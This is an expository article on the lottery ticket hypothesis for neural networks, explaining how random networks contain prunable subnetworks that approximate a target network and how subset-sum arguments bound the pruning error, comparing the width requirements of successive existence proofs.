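# Lottery ticket theory: why a random neural network contains sparse subnetworks that match a trained one, and how the pruning error is bounded

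## What the lottery ticket claims say and what a proof must show

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them step by step until the network does its task well. The lottery ticket hypothesis is the claim that a large random network already contains a much smaller one that could do the same job, and that deleting the other weights would uncover it. Researchers test one form of the claim by training the smaller network on its own. In a stronger form, the smaller network works without any training, and theorists have proved versions of this form since 2020.

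### Networks and masks

The first theorems deal with feed-forward networks, in which a list of numbers passes through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix and then, except at the last layer, applies a simple function to every entry of the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with three layers is the composition

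f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x)),

and its weights are the entries of W₁, W₂ and W₃. The number of matrices is the depth. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it, that is, of entries it passes on. Practical networks also add a constant, the bias, at each neuron; most of the early proofs leave biases out.

A mask is a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as a weight matrix. Pruning multiplies the two entry by entry (written ⊙), so a one keeps a weight unchanged and a zero deletes it. For example, applying the mask (1, 0, 1) to a neuron with weights (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) gives (0.8, 0, 0.5). On the input (1, 2, −1), the original sum is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into 0, while the pruned neuron outputs 0.3, so deleting a weight can switch a neuron on. Under the strong claim, one may only choose which random weights to keep, without changing their values.

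### Two claims under one name

Engineers have pruned networks since at least the 1980s to reduce their size and the computation needed to run them. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, noted that pruning can remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting accuracy, but that the pruned networks trained poorly from scratch. They avoided this problem by training the full network, deleting the weights of smallest magnitude, resetting the remaining weights to their initial random values, and training again.

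Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss (its error on held-out data) at step j, with test accuracy a. Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that there is a mask, with far fewer ones than the network has weights, under which the same initial weights train to a test accuracy of at least a in at most j steps. They named these subnetworks winning tickets because they had won a lottery in the draw of initial weights. Such a subnetwork is a trained lottery ticket, often called a weak lottery ticket in the literature.

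The strong claim grew out of a 2019 observation by Hattie Zhou and colleagues that winning tickets did better than chance even before retraining. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) then conjectured that a large enough random network contains a strong lottery ticket, an untrained subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with the same number of parameters. They introduced edge-popup, an algorithm that searches for such subnetworks, and gave a rough argument for why they should exist. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork is good, and S the number of subnetworks. The chance that none is good is then about (1 − q)^S. If q is one in a million and S is ten million, this is roughly 0.00005, and S grows very fast with width. But the argument gives no width at which a ticket becomes likely, and it treats overlapping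 subnetworks as independent draws even though they share weights. A proof has to fix both problems.

The stronger-sounding claim is the one with the theorems. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and colleagues, 2024) explains that this claim doesn't involve training, so a proof doesn't have to analyse training dynamics. It only has to deal with random numbers and which of them to keep.

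### The strong claim with its quantifiers

Every proof involves three networks, which Burkholz (2022), in *Most Activation Functions Can Win the Lottery Without Excessive Depth*, calls the target, the source and the lottery ticket. The target f is the smaller network whose function we want to reproduce. The source g is the larger, randomly initialised network, and the lottery ticket ĝ is what remains of the source after pruning.

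Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof. They fixed a target, drew every weight of a wider and deeper source uniformly from the interval [−1, 1], and showed that

P( some mask makes ‖f(x) − ĝ(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of the vector x, ε is the largest error allowed, and δ is the failure probability. If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, then in at least 95% of random draws the source has a mask that keeps its output within 0.01 of the target's on every input in the unit ball. In the remaining draws there may be no such mask. Some papers use ε for both the error and the failure probability.

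The order of the choices matters. The random weights are drawn first. The mask is chosen next and may depend on both the weights and the target. The input comes last, and the mask must stay the same for every input.

The statement includes no data set or accuracy figure, but two functions that are close usually have similar accuracy. If the target is a classifier and its top score on some input beats the runner-up by more than 2ε, the ticket picks the same class, because each of its scores is within ε of the target's. When the target's top two scores are within 2ε of each other, the ticket may pick a different class.

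*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) states the strong hypothesis even more broadly, replacing the target network with any continuous function on a closed and bounded set. This follows from the narrower version because neural networks can approximate any such function, and Malach and colleagues drew that corollary themselves. The broad wording leaves out that a complicated function needs a large target network, which in turn needs an even larger source network.

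The theorem needs some limit on input length, such as the restriction to length at most 1, because any nonzero error grows without bound as the input is scaled up. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(αx) = αf(x) for every α ≥ 0, and so does the difference between two such networks. If target and ticket disagree by 0.01 at some x of length 1, they disagree by 10 at 1000x. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM* and add that they chose the radius 1 only for convenience. Proving the theorem with ε/r in place of ε covers inputs of length up to r.

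### One target, or all of them at once

Malach and colleagues named the target before anyone drew the random weights. Pensia and colleagues proved something stronger. The two statements differ only in where "for every f" stands:

- per target: for every f, P( some mask brings ĝ within ε of f ) ≥ 1 − δ;
- uniform: P( for every f, some mask brings ĝ within ε of f ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the uniform version, f can be any network of a fixed shape whose weight matrices do not increase the length of any vector. The same random source network is used for every such f, with a different mask for each.

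A guarantee that each target succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ does not imply that any single random draw works for all targets. For example, with 100 targets and δ = 0.01, the targets could fail on non-overlapping sets that each contain 1% of the draws. Each target would then succeed on 99% of the draws, but no draw would work for all 100.

The standard tool for closing such gaps is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of the 100 targets fails with probability at most 0.0001, all of them succeed with probability at least 0.99. The events need not be independent, so the bound still applies when they all depend on the same random weights.

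There are infinitely many possible targets, so a union bound cannot sum over them directly. One solution is to use a grid, because if every grid point can be approximated closely, so can the values in between, with a slightly larger error. Natale and colleagues extend a guarantee for each target to all targets in the simpler problem of approximating a number with a sum of k random numbers. They first show that any one value within range can be reached with some constant probability. They then raise that probability by repetition and use a union bound to cover all the values at once, which increases the number of random numbers needed by a logarithmic factor. Pensia and colleagues could skip this step because they build on George Lueker's 1998 theorem, which already covers every value in an interval simultaneously.

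The version needed depends on when the target is chosen. The per-target theorem is enough if a task and its training data determine the target, and the source's weights are random and independent of both. The uniform theorem is necessary if a single random network will be reused for many tasks, or if the target is chosen after looking at the source. For impossibility results, the weaker, per-target version is preferable, because a source too small for it is also too small for the uniform version. Pensia and colleagues proved their lower bound on the size of the source against the per-target version. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) proves the uniform version for weights of limited numerical precision.

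### Which network the ticket matches

Ramanujan and colleagues compared the ticket with a trained network of the ticket's size. Later papers stated the conjecture more loosely. Malach and colleagues compare the ticket with "the large trained network" in their introduction. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) uses nearly the same phrase in its abstract, and *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) uses "the trained dense network". A reader could easily conclude from this wording that pruning a random network yields the same network that training it would have produced.

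These papers' theorems compare the pruned source with a separate, smaller target. They do not prove that pruning a source can match the result of training that same source, which is false in general. If a source has a single weight with random value 0.37, pruning can produce only 0.37 or 0, while training might produce 0.9. A source with m weights has 2^m masks and so at most 2^m pruned versions. Its trained versions form a continuum, and a finite set cannot come arbitrarily close to all of them.

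On a particular task, the source may still contain a ticket as good as its trained version, provided some much smaller network can also do the task that well. Ramanujan and colleagues found untrained subnetworks of wide, deep networks that matched the trained dense network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. Equal accuracy on one data set is much weaker than closeness on every input, and the theorems do not predict that a source contains a subnetwork as accurate as its own trained version.

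The target can be any network whose weights are within the size limits, whether or not it has been trained. In practice, nobody has the target network. Kumar and colleagues call it "merely a proof artifact" and note that identifying one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

The strong claim does not imply the original one either, despite its name. It puts no limit on how many weights the mask keeps, and Natale and colleagues point out that in most earlier proofs the ticket is about as large as the source network. It also does not establish whether a strong ticket would train well, which Christopherson and colleagues treat as an experimental question.

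Proving that a suitable mask exists also doesn't show how to find it. In the proofs, what Orseau and colleagues call an "oracle" does the pruning by reading the target network's weights and choosing the mask to fit them. This requires a target network, and anyone who has one already has a good small network. By 2026, Christopherson and colleagues regarded existence as settled and finding the subnetwork as the central difficulty.

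### From a whole network to a single weight

The strong claim is about the output of an entire network, but the randomness is in the individual weights. A proof therefore has to show that small errors in the weights cause only a small error in the output, which it does using two measures of stretching.

The operator norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, or equivalently the largest value of ‖Wx‖ over all x of length 1. Malach and colleagues and Pensia and colleagues both require ‖W‖ ≤ 1 for every layer of the target. This is stricter than limiting each weight to 1 in absolute value. For example, the 2×2 matrix with every entry equal to 1 meets the weight limit but has operator norm 2, because it sends (1, 1) to (2, 2).

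The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. Orseau and colleagues list it as 1 for the ReLU and tanh activations and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid, so two numbers 0.4 apart are at most 0.1 apart after the sigmoid. A layer with operator norm 2 followed by a ReLU can increase an error of 0.01 to at most 0.02, but ten such layers could increase it to more than 10. When every norm is at most 1, no layer enlarges an incoming error, so the proof only has to account for the new error that each layer adds.

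That new error comes from the weights. If every entry of a 100×100 matrix is off by at most 0.0001, the operator norm of the error matrix is at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. All 10,000 weights must be this accurate at once. By the union bound, this happens with probability at least 0.99 if each weight fails with probability at most one in a million. The remaining question is how many random weights the source must supply so that, with at most that probability of failure, some of them combine to within 0.0001 of a given value.

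## Imitating one weight with random weights

To replace one target weight w, the pruned source must reproduce the map x → wx for every x between −1 and 1. Pruning can only keep or delete each random weight, so the source has a layer of extra neurons between the input and the output, which creates many parallel paths. The path through neuron j has an incoming weight aⱼ and an outgoing weight bⱼ, and adds bⱼσ(aⱼx) to the output. The mask determines which paths remain. If the remaining paths together multiply x by some ŵ within ε of w, the output error is |ŵ − w|·|x|, which is at most ε because |x| ≤ 1.

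### One path for each sign

No single path can imitate x → wx, because the ReLU outputs zero whenever aⱼx is negative. A path with a = 0.5 and b = 0.8 gives 0.4x for positive x and nothing for negative x. All the proofs get around this with the identity

x = σ(x) − σ(−x).

For x = 3 the right-hand side is 3 − 0, and for x = −3 it is 0 − 3. Applied to wx, the identity becomes wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx). The source therefore needs one path with a positive incoming weight for positive inputs and another with a negative incoming weight for negative inputs. On each path, the product ab must be close to w. The path above and a second path with a = −0.5 and b = −0.8 could together imitate w = 0.4. At x = −1 the second path gives −0.8 × σ(0.5) = −0.4, which equals wx.

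Only one of the two paths is active for any input, so their errors never add up. Orseau and colleagues and Pensia and colleagues still allow each path an error of only ε/2. This is stricter than necessary, but it adds few neurons when their number depends on the logarithm of ε. The probabilities of failure do add up, because both paths have to exist.

The 100×100 example required an error of at most 0.0001 per weight and a failure probability of at most one in a million. Applying the same requirements to the known methods shows how much they differ.

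### Waiting for one good neuron

To imitate a positive weight w, Malach and colleagues look for a neuron with an incoming weight within ε of w and an outgoing weight within ε of 1. For negative inputs, they look for another neuron with weights close to −w and −1. If |w| is at most ε, they delete all the random weights, since zero is close enough to w. If w is larger than ε, any incoming weight within ε of w has the correct sign.

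With weights uniform on [−1, 1], the outgoing weight falls between 1 − ε and 1 with probability ε/2. The incoming weight is within ε of w with probability ε if w is well inside the interval, and ε/2 if w = 1, where half of the window lies outside. A given neuron is therefore suitable with probability at least ε²/4. The chance that none of k neurons is suitable is at most

(1 − ε²/4)^k ≤ exp(−kε²/4),

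which is at most δ/2 once k ≥ (4/ε²) ln(2/δ). By the union bound, both neurons then exist with probability at least 1 − δ. The error in the product is

|ab − w| ≤ |b|·|a − w| + |b − 1|·|w| ≤ 2ε.

Meeting the benchmark this way requires an ε of 0.00005. At that value, the formula gives about 23 billion hidden neurons to imitate one weight, and the mask keeps two of those neurons.

The square in ε² is there because two random numbers must both land near their target values. If a single random number could replace w directly, it would have to land in a window of width 2ε, which happens with probability about ε. About 1/ε draws would then give a reasonable chance of success, and about 138,000 would meet the benchmark.

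Many of the extra neurons are unnecessary, because only the product ab affects the output. For w = 0.4, the pairs (0.4, 1), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5) all work equally well. In the sketch before their formal proof, Malach and colleagues match only the product, which makes each neuron's probability of success proportional to ε. This advantage disappears when w is near 1, since two numbers below 1 have a product near 1 only if both are near 1. Their theorem mostly avoids this case by limiting the target's weights to 1/√m in a layer with m inputs. But even when the number of neurons grows only as 1/ε, each further decimal place of accuracy requires ten times as many.

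### Building the weight from shrinking pieces

Orseau and colleagues reduced the number of random weights needed to roughly the logarithm of 1/ε by adding several paths together. This resembles writing a number in binary. For example, 0.36 is close to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 0.359375, and each further binary digit halves the largest possible error. Random weights are never exact powers of 1/2, so the construction has to use pieces of roughly the right size.

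Fix a ratio γ below 1 and divide the range of sizes into intervals, the i-th running from γ^(i+1) to γ^i. Suppose the random sample contains one number vᵢ in each of the first k intervals. To approximate a target weight w between 0 and 1, start with the remainder r₀ = w and go through the vᵢ from largest to smallest. If the current remainder is greater than γ^i, keep vᵢ and subtract it from the remainder. Otherwise, delete vᵢ.

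If w = 0.36 and γ = 2/3, the first two thresholds, 0.667 and 0.444, are above w, so the first two pieces are pruned. The third threshold, 0.296, is below w, so the third piece is kept. If that piece is 0.25, the remainder is 0.11, which is below the fourth and fifth thresholds but above the sixth, 0.088. A sixth piece of 0.07 leaves 0.04, which is below the seventh threshold and just above the eighth. An eighth piece of 0.03 leaves 0.01. The three kept pieces add up to 0.35.

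The procedure works if the remainder after step i is always between 0 and γ^i. It never becomes negative, because vᵢ is at most γ^i and the procedure subtracts it only from something larger. The upper limit is clear when the procedure deletes the piece. When it keeps the piece, the remainder was at most γ^(i−1) and the piece was at least γ^(i+1), so the new remainder is at most

γ^(i−1) − γ^(i+1) = (1/γ − γ)γ^i.

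This is at most γ^i exactly when 1/γ − γ ≤ 1, or equivalently γ² + γ ≥ 1. The smallest such γ is (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, so the base 1/γ can be at most the golden ratio, about 1.618.

Base 2 fails because a piece may be much smaller than the top of its interval. With γ = 1/2, the first piece could be 0.26. Subtracting it from w = 1 leaves 0.74, but the later pieces add up to at most 1/2. A smaller base makes the intervals narrower relative to the pieces, so later pieces can always make up the shortfall. Orseau and colleagues use 3/2 for convenience. After k steps the remainder is at most γ^k, so about log(1/ε)/log(1/γ) pieces reduce the error to ε.

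The sample must still contain a number in every interval. Uniform draws would rarely land in the smallest interval, whose width is proportional to ε, so the number of draws needed would return to about 1/ε. Orseau and colleagues instead draw the numbers from a density proportional to 1/v. The integral of 1/v from γ^(i+1) to γ^i is ln(1/γ) for every i, so each interval has the same probability, 1/k′, where k′ = 1 + log(1/ε)/log(1/γ).

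A given interval stays empty after m draws with probability at most exp(−m/k′). There are at most k′ intervals, so the union bound puts the chance of any empty interval at no more than k′ exp(−m/k′). This is at most δ when

m ≥ k′ ln(k′/δ).

For the benchmark, with base 3/2, k′ is about 23.7 and m is 403. The procedure keeps at most 23 of these 403 numbers. The same 403 numbers work for every w between 0 and 1, because the only random requirement is that no interval is empty, which doesn't depend on w.

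In the network, each number is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, both drawn from a symmetric version of the 1/v density. Only a quarter of the neurons have the signs needed for positive inputs, and another quarter have the signs needed for negative inputs. The product also has a somewhat lower density than a number drawn directly. Orseau and colleagues cover both losses with a factor of 8, which brings the benchmark to about 3,600 neurons, compared with 23 billion for single-neuron matching.

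The drawback is that networks do not usually start with weights of density 1/v. The range of this density also depends on the accuracy wanted, because it has to reach down to about ε. Orseau and colleagues give variants that do not depend on ε, one of which needs a further factor of about log(1/ε). They also found in experiments that uniform and Gaussian weights worked nearly as well, but they could not prove this and left it as a conjecture. Pensia and colleagues, working independently at the same time, had the argument that was missing from the proof.

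### Adding up any subset

Pensia and colleagues drop the requirement that the pieces have particular sizes. Suppose the target is 0.36 and the available numbers are 0.81, −0.52, 0.23, −0.14 and 0.66. The best single number is 0.23, which misses by 0.13. But five numbers have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and the subset with the closest sum, 0.66 − 0.52 + 0.23 = 0.37, misses by only 0.01.

The random subset sum problem is to find how many random numbers are needed for some subset to have a sum within ε of a target. The number of subsets doubles with each new number, while the range of their sums grows much more slowly. Twenty uniform draws from [−1, 1] have more than a million subset sums, and on average about 46 of them are within 0.0001 of a target near zero. If a single draw had to be that close to the target by itself, it would take 10,000 draws to get one match on average.

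Counting also gives a lower limit on how many random numbers are needed. Each subset sum covers targets in an interval of length 2ε, so the 2^n subset sums of n numbers can cover [−1, 1] only if 2^n × 2ε ≥ 2. For ε = 0.0001, this requires at least 14 numbers, whatever their values.

A high average number of hits does not guarantee a hit, because subset sums are not independent and the hits could be concentrated in a few lucky draws. In the example, −0.52, −0.14 and 0.66 add up to zero, so including all three changes nothing, which is the main reason the 32 subsets have only 27 different sums. All n numbers are positive with probability 2^(−n), and then no subset reaches a negative target, so n must grow with log(1/δ) as well as with log(1/ε). One way to control the dependence is to show that pairs of subsets rarely hit the target together more often than independent ones would, as Natale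 and colleagues do for subsets of a fixed size.

Pensia and colleagues use the following form of Lueker's 1998 theorem. There is a constant C such that if n numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from [−1, 1] and n ≥ C log(2/min(ε, δ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every z between −1/2 and 1/2 is within ε of the sum of some subset of them. A target weight with absolute value between 1/2 and 1 can be split into two halves, each approximated with a separate group of numbers.

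### Why the number is logarithmic

*Revisiting the Random Subset Sum Problem* (Da Cunha, D'Amore and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler proof of Lueker's theorem. The proof reveals the random numbers one at a time and calls a point in [−1, 1] covered if it is within ε of a subset sum of the numbers revealed so far. It tracks v, the fraction of the interval that is covered. At the start the only sum is 0, from the empty set, so v = ε. Each new number X adds a sum X + s for every existing sum s. The covered set therefore gains a copy of itself shifted by X, and v increases by the fraction of the interval that the copy newly covers.

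On average, the share after the next number is at least

v · (1 + (1 − v)/4).

As a window of length 1 slides from [−1, 0] to [0, 1], it must at some position contain exactly half of the covered set, because the two end positions together contain the whole set. The covered set has length 2v, so the covered points in that window have total length v and the uncovered points have total length 1 − v. Any two points in the window are at most 1 apart, so the shift from a covered point to an uncovered one lies within the range of X, where the density is 1/2. Each uncovered point in the window therefore becomes covered with probability at least v/2. The expected gain in length is at least v(1 − v)/2, or v(1 − v)/4 as a share of an interval of length 2.

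While the share v is below 1/2, each number multiplies it by at least 9/8 on average. Rare, enormous jumps could in principle produce this average, so Da Cunha and colleagues count only the part of the copy that started inside [−1, 1], which can at most double v. With the jumps capped, each number must increase v by a factor of at least 17/16 with probability at least 1/15, whatever happened earlier. Getting from ε to 1/2 takes about log(1/(2ε))/log(17/16) such increases, which is where the logarithm comes from.

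Once v passes 1/2, each new number reduces the uncovered share, on average, to at most 7/8 of its previous size. After t more numbers, the average uncovered share is at most (1/2)(7/8)^t, so the probability that the share still exceeds ε/2 is at most (1/ε)(7/8)^t. If the share is at most ε/2, the uncovered set has total length at most ε, so every uncovered point is within ε of a covered point and therefore within 2ε of a subset sum. Running the proof with ε/2 in place of ε reduces that distance to ε.

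Lueker tracked the same share but used only certain subsets. He had to apply a nonlinear transformation before using a concentration inequality for martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value equals the current one. Da Cunha and colleagues avoided the transformation and used only tools from an undergraduate course. Kumar and colleagues later adapted this argument to weights with a limited number of possible values.

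The simpler proof has large explicit constants, so its bound for the benchmark is about 17,000 numbers, far fewer than the 138,000 single draws but about forty times the 403 that suffice under the 1/v density. The true requirement for uniform numbers appears to be much smaller. Pensia and colleagues tested this on a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons that recognised handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. For each of its 397,000 weights, they drew about 21 fresh uniform numbers from a range fitted to the network and searched for a subset whose sum was within 0.01 of the weight. Most of the errors were well below 0.01, and the accuracy did not change. Finding the best subset is hard in general, and the search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

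### From subset sums back to the network

That experiment replaced each weight directly with a sum of random numbers. In a pruned ReLU network, the numbers available for the sum are products of two weights, and positive and negative values of x need separate paths. Pensia and colleagues therefore split 2n hidden neurons into two groups of n.

Pruning removes every neuron with a negative incoming weight from one group. The remaining neurons output zero for negative x, and each contributes abx for positive x. Keeping a subset S of them gives an output of x times the sum of ab over S, so imitating w becomes a subset sum problem. If the products were the five numbers in the example, the pruned group would compute 0.37x instead of 0.36x. In the other group, pruning removes the neurons with positive incoming weights and keeps a subset chosen in the same way for negative x. Each group fails with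 probability at most ε/2 when n is at least a constant times log(2/ε), so both succeed with probability at least 1 − ε.

The products are not uniform, however. If a is uniform on [0, 1] and b on [−1, 1], Pensia and colleagues calculate that ab has density (1/2) ln(1/|z|), which has a sharp peak at zero and falls to zero at ±1. Lueker's theorem still applies, because it extends to any distribution that contains a uniform part. This means that the distribution can be written as

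P = (1 − α)Q + αU[−c, c],

where U[−c, c] is the uniform distribution on an interval around zero, α and c are positive constants, and Q is any other distribution. A draw from P is then the same as tossing a biased coin and drawing from U[−c, c] with probability α and from Q otherwise. Among n draws, about αn come from the uniform part. The mask can delete all the others, and Lueker's theorem, rescaled to the interval [−c, c], applies to those that remain. Nobody needs to know which draws came from which part, since the theorem only asserts that a good subset exists.

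The density of the products is at least (1/2) ln 2 ≈ 0.35 everywhere between −1/2 and 1/2, so a fraction α ≈ 0.35 of them can be treated as uniform draws from that interval. Half of the neurons in each group have an incoming weight of the wrong sign, which leaves about 17 in every 100 that behave like uniform draws. This increases the constant in front of the logarithm but does not change the logarithm. The same reasoning applies to other initialisations. For example, the standard normal density is at least 0.24 between −1 and 1, so about 48% of normal draws can be treated as uniform on that interval.

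Some condition on the distribution is necessary. If all the numbers lie between 0.5 and 1, no subset sum falls strictly between 0 and 0.5, so the target 0.36 can't be closely approximated however many numbers there are. The uniform part around zero is sufficient but not necessary. Numbers drawn uniformly from [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1] are never near zero, but the sum of a negative one and a positive one often is, and the distribution of such sums contains a uniform part around zero.

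## Building a layer and a whole network from imitated weights

Pensia and colleagues showed that d groups of random neurons in the source's hidden layer are enough to imitate a target layer with d inputs and d outputs. Giving each of the target layer's d² weights its own group would take d² groups, but all the weights that multiply the same input can share one.

### One block of neurons for each input

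Suppose the target layer multiplies the input x = (x₁, …, x_d) by a matrix W, whose entry wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to output i. The source's construction uses two random layers to imitate it. The first connects the d inputs to a wide hidden layer, and the second connects the hidden layer to d output neurons. Before pruning, every hidden neuron applies the ReLU to a weighted sum of all the inputs, so it can't be used to imitate a single weight.

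The construction therefore divides the hidden neurons into d blocks of n neurons each. In block j, the mask deletes every incoming weight except the one from xⱼ. With three inputs and two neurons per block, the mask keeps 6 of the 18 weights in the first layer. This part of the mask is the same for every target and every random draw.

A hidden neuron k in block j now outputs σ(aₖxⱼ), where aₖ is its one remaining incoming weight. Output neuron i receives

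Σⱼ Σₖ sᵢₖ bᵢₖ σ(aₖxⱼ),

where k runs over block j, bᵢₖ is the random weight from hidden neuron k to output i, and sᵢₖ is 0 if the mask deletes that weight and 1 if it keeps it. For each j, the inner sum has to be close to wᵢⱼxⱼ. This is the single-weight problem again, with half of each block handling positive inputs and the other half negative ones.

### Why all outputs can use the same blocks

Suppose the first input has a target weight of 0.36 to output 1 and −0.2 to output 2. Consider only positive inputs and a block of three neurons:

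| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight to output 1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product for output 1 | 0.63 | −0.30 | 0.16 |
| Weight to output 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Product for output 2 | 0.72 | −0.15 | −0.08 |

Keeping neurons 1 and 2 gives 0.33 for output 1, and keeping neurons 2 and 3 gives −0.23 for output 2. Both sums are within 0.03 of their targets, and neuron 2 contributes to both.

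The two choices do not interfere because the mask deletes weights in the second layer, where each output has its own weights. Deleting the weight from neuron 3 to output 1 leaves neuron 3's weight to output 2 in place. Deleting a neuron's incoming weight instead would remove the neuron for every output, so the two kinds of deletion are equivalent only when there is one output.

Sharing a block makes the subset sum problems of different outputs dependent. For example, if all the incoming weights in a block are tiny, only small products are available to every output. Within one problem, however, the products are independent, because each comes from a different neuron with its own incoming and outgoing weight. Lueker's theorem therefore applies to each problem separately, and the union bound combines the results, since it doesn't require the problems to be independent of each other.

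The hidden layer has d blocks of n neurons, so it is dn neurons wide. Each of the two random matrices has d × dn entries, so the source has 2n random weights for every target weight.

### Making every weight accurate at once

A target with L layers of width d has up to d²L weights, and all of them must be accurate in the same random draw. By the union bound, it is enough if each weight fails with probability at most δ/(d²L). The proof divides the allowed error in a similar way, to roughly ε/(d²L) per weight, and the limit on the operator norms stops errors from growing as they pass through later layers. Each block then needs

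n = C log(d²L / min(ε, δ))

neurons, where C is a constant that Pensia and colleagues do not calculate.

With d = 100 and L = 10, the target has 100,000 weights. If ε = δ = 0.01 for the whole network, the allowed error and failure probability for each weight drop from 0.01 to 10⁻⁷. The natural logarithm in the formula then rises from 4.6 to 16.1, so each block is 3.5 times as large as it would be for a single weight. In the method of waiting for one good neuron, the number of neurons grows as 1/ε², so the same change would multiply that number by more than ten billion.

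The union bound runs only over the positions of the weights, since Lueker's theorem already covers all their values. It is visible in Kumar and colleagues' theorem for weights of limited precision, which gives a success probability of at least 1 − 4d²L·exp(−C′n) for a constant C′. The bound on the failure probability grows linearly with the number of target weights and shrinks exponentially with the number of neurons in each block.

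Repeating the construction for every target layer gives a source network of depth 2L, in which wide layers of dn neurons alternate with layers of d neurons. If all the source's layers are wide, the mask can delete the surplus neurons. Pensia and colleagues add that the target can replace ReLU with any activation whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, provided the source's even-numbered layers use the same activation and its odd-numbered layers stay ReLU or linear.

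### The existence theorems side by side

Malach et al., Orseau et al. and Pensia et al. all use two source layers for each target layer. Burkholz later reduced this to roughly one. In the table, d is the target's width, L is its depth, and the last column gives the width of the source's enlarged layers.

| Proof | Conditions on the target | Random weights | Source depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
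| Malach and colleagues | Operator norms at most 1; weights at most 1/√d | Uniform on [−1, 1] | 2L | About (64d⁵L²/ε²) log(2d²L/δ) |
| Orseau and colleagues | Bounded weights; larger norms allowed at a cost | Density proportional to 1/v | 2L | Order d² log(dL/ε) when norms are at most 1 |
| Pensia and colleagues | Operator norms at most 1 | Uniform on [−1, 1] | 2L | C d log(d²L/min(ε, δ)) |
| Burkholz | Weights and biases at most 1; norms affect the allowed error | Uniform, with the first layers scaled to suit the activation | L+1 | Order d log(dL/min(ε, δ)) for suitable targets |

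The bound of Malach and colleagues contains the fifth power of d for two reasons. First, they give each of the d² weights in a layer its own set of candidate neurons. Second, they need each weight to be accurate to about ε/(4Ld^1.5). Finding a neuron whose two random weights are both that close to the required values takes a number of candidates proportional to the inverse square of this accuracy, which contributes a factor of d³L²/ε². The ticket itself has at most four times as many weights as the target network, because it keeps at most two neurons per target weight, each with one incoming and one outgoing connection.

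Orseau and colleagues compared their bound with this earlier one for a target network of width 100 and depth 10, with ε = δ = 0.01 and operator norms at most 1. The earlier bound gives as many as 2·10¹⁵ sampled neurons per target weight, and theirs gives at most 630, or 2,450 without the limit on the norms. At 630 per target weight, each wide layer still has about 6.3 million neurons, and the random network has about 125,000 weights for every weight of the target.

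Part of Orseau and colleagues' improvement comes from sampling neurons for the whole layer at once rather than separately for each target weight. Separate sampling would take about 6,400 neurons per weight, because each sample would have to be large enough to make an empty interval extremely unlikely. They sort the pooled neurons by the signs of their weights and the size of the product. The layer needs 10,000 neurons in each category, one for each target weight. Counts that large stay close to their averages, so sampling about twice as many neurons as would fill the categories on average is enough.

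The procedure can also reuse neurons. A hidden neuron has 100 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, and testing it for one target weight uses only one of each. If those two are unsuitable, the procedure can test the same neuron for a different input and output, whose weights it has not yet examined. This reduces the number of neurons needed to 144 per target weight.

In both versions, each neuron the mask keeps helps imitate only one target weight. Pensia and colleagues reuse each neuron for every output, which reduces the width by a factor of d. This saving does not depend on uniform weights. If each of the 100 inputs had a block of 6,400 of Orseau and colleagues' neurons, shared by all 100 outputs, the layer would need only 64 neurons per target weight. Pensia and colleagues' theorem does not give such a figure because its constant is unspecified.

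### Imitating each target layer with one source layer

In a source of depth 2L, half of the layers exist only to create parallel paths. A random network can then contain only targets half as deep as itself, which matters because shallow networks sometimes need many more weights. In Burkholz's example, approximating x² to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε parameters in a shallow ReLU network but only about log(1/ε) in a sufficiently deep one.

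Malach and colleagues had already proved that, in the special case of a two-layer target, three random layers are enough rather than four. They pick one neuron from the many in the source's second hidden layer, choosing one whose outgoing weight happens to be close to the target's final weight, then prune its incoming connections until it computes the right function. Because this still relies on finding a single random weight that is close enough, the width grows polynomially in 1/ε. An earlier proof by Jonas Fischer and Burkholz for depth L+1 had the same problem and covered only extremely sparse targets.

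Burkholz (2022) used a subset sum instead of a single random number close to the target weight. Suppose m neurons in a source layer all output approximately the same value y, the output of one target neuron. Their random weights to some neuron in the next layer are c₁, …, c_m. If the mask keeps a subset S of these connections, the next neuron receives approximately y times the sum of the weights in S. If this sum is close to the target weight w, the connections together imitate w, with no extra layer in between. With the five numbers from the earlier subset sum example, the best subset for w = 0.36 sums to 0.37, so the next neuron would receive about 0.37y.

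This step doesn't need separate paths for positive and negative values, because every copy passes on the same y. The numbers in the sum are also single uniform weights instead of products, so the same accuracy requires fewer of them.

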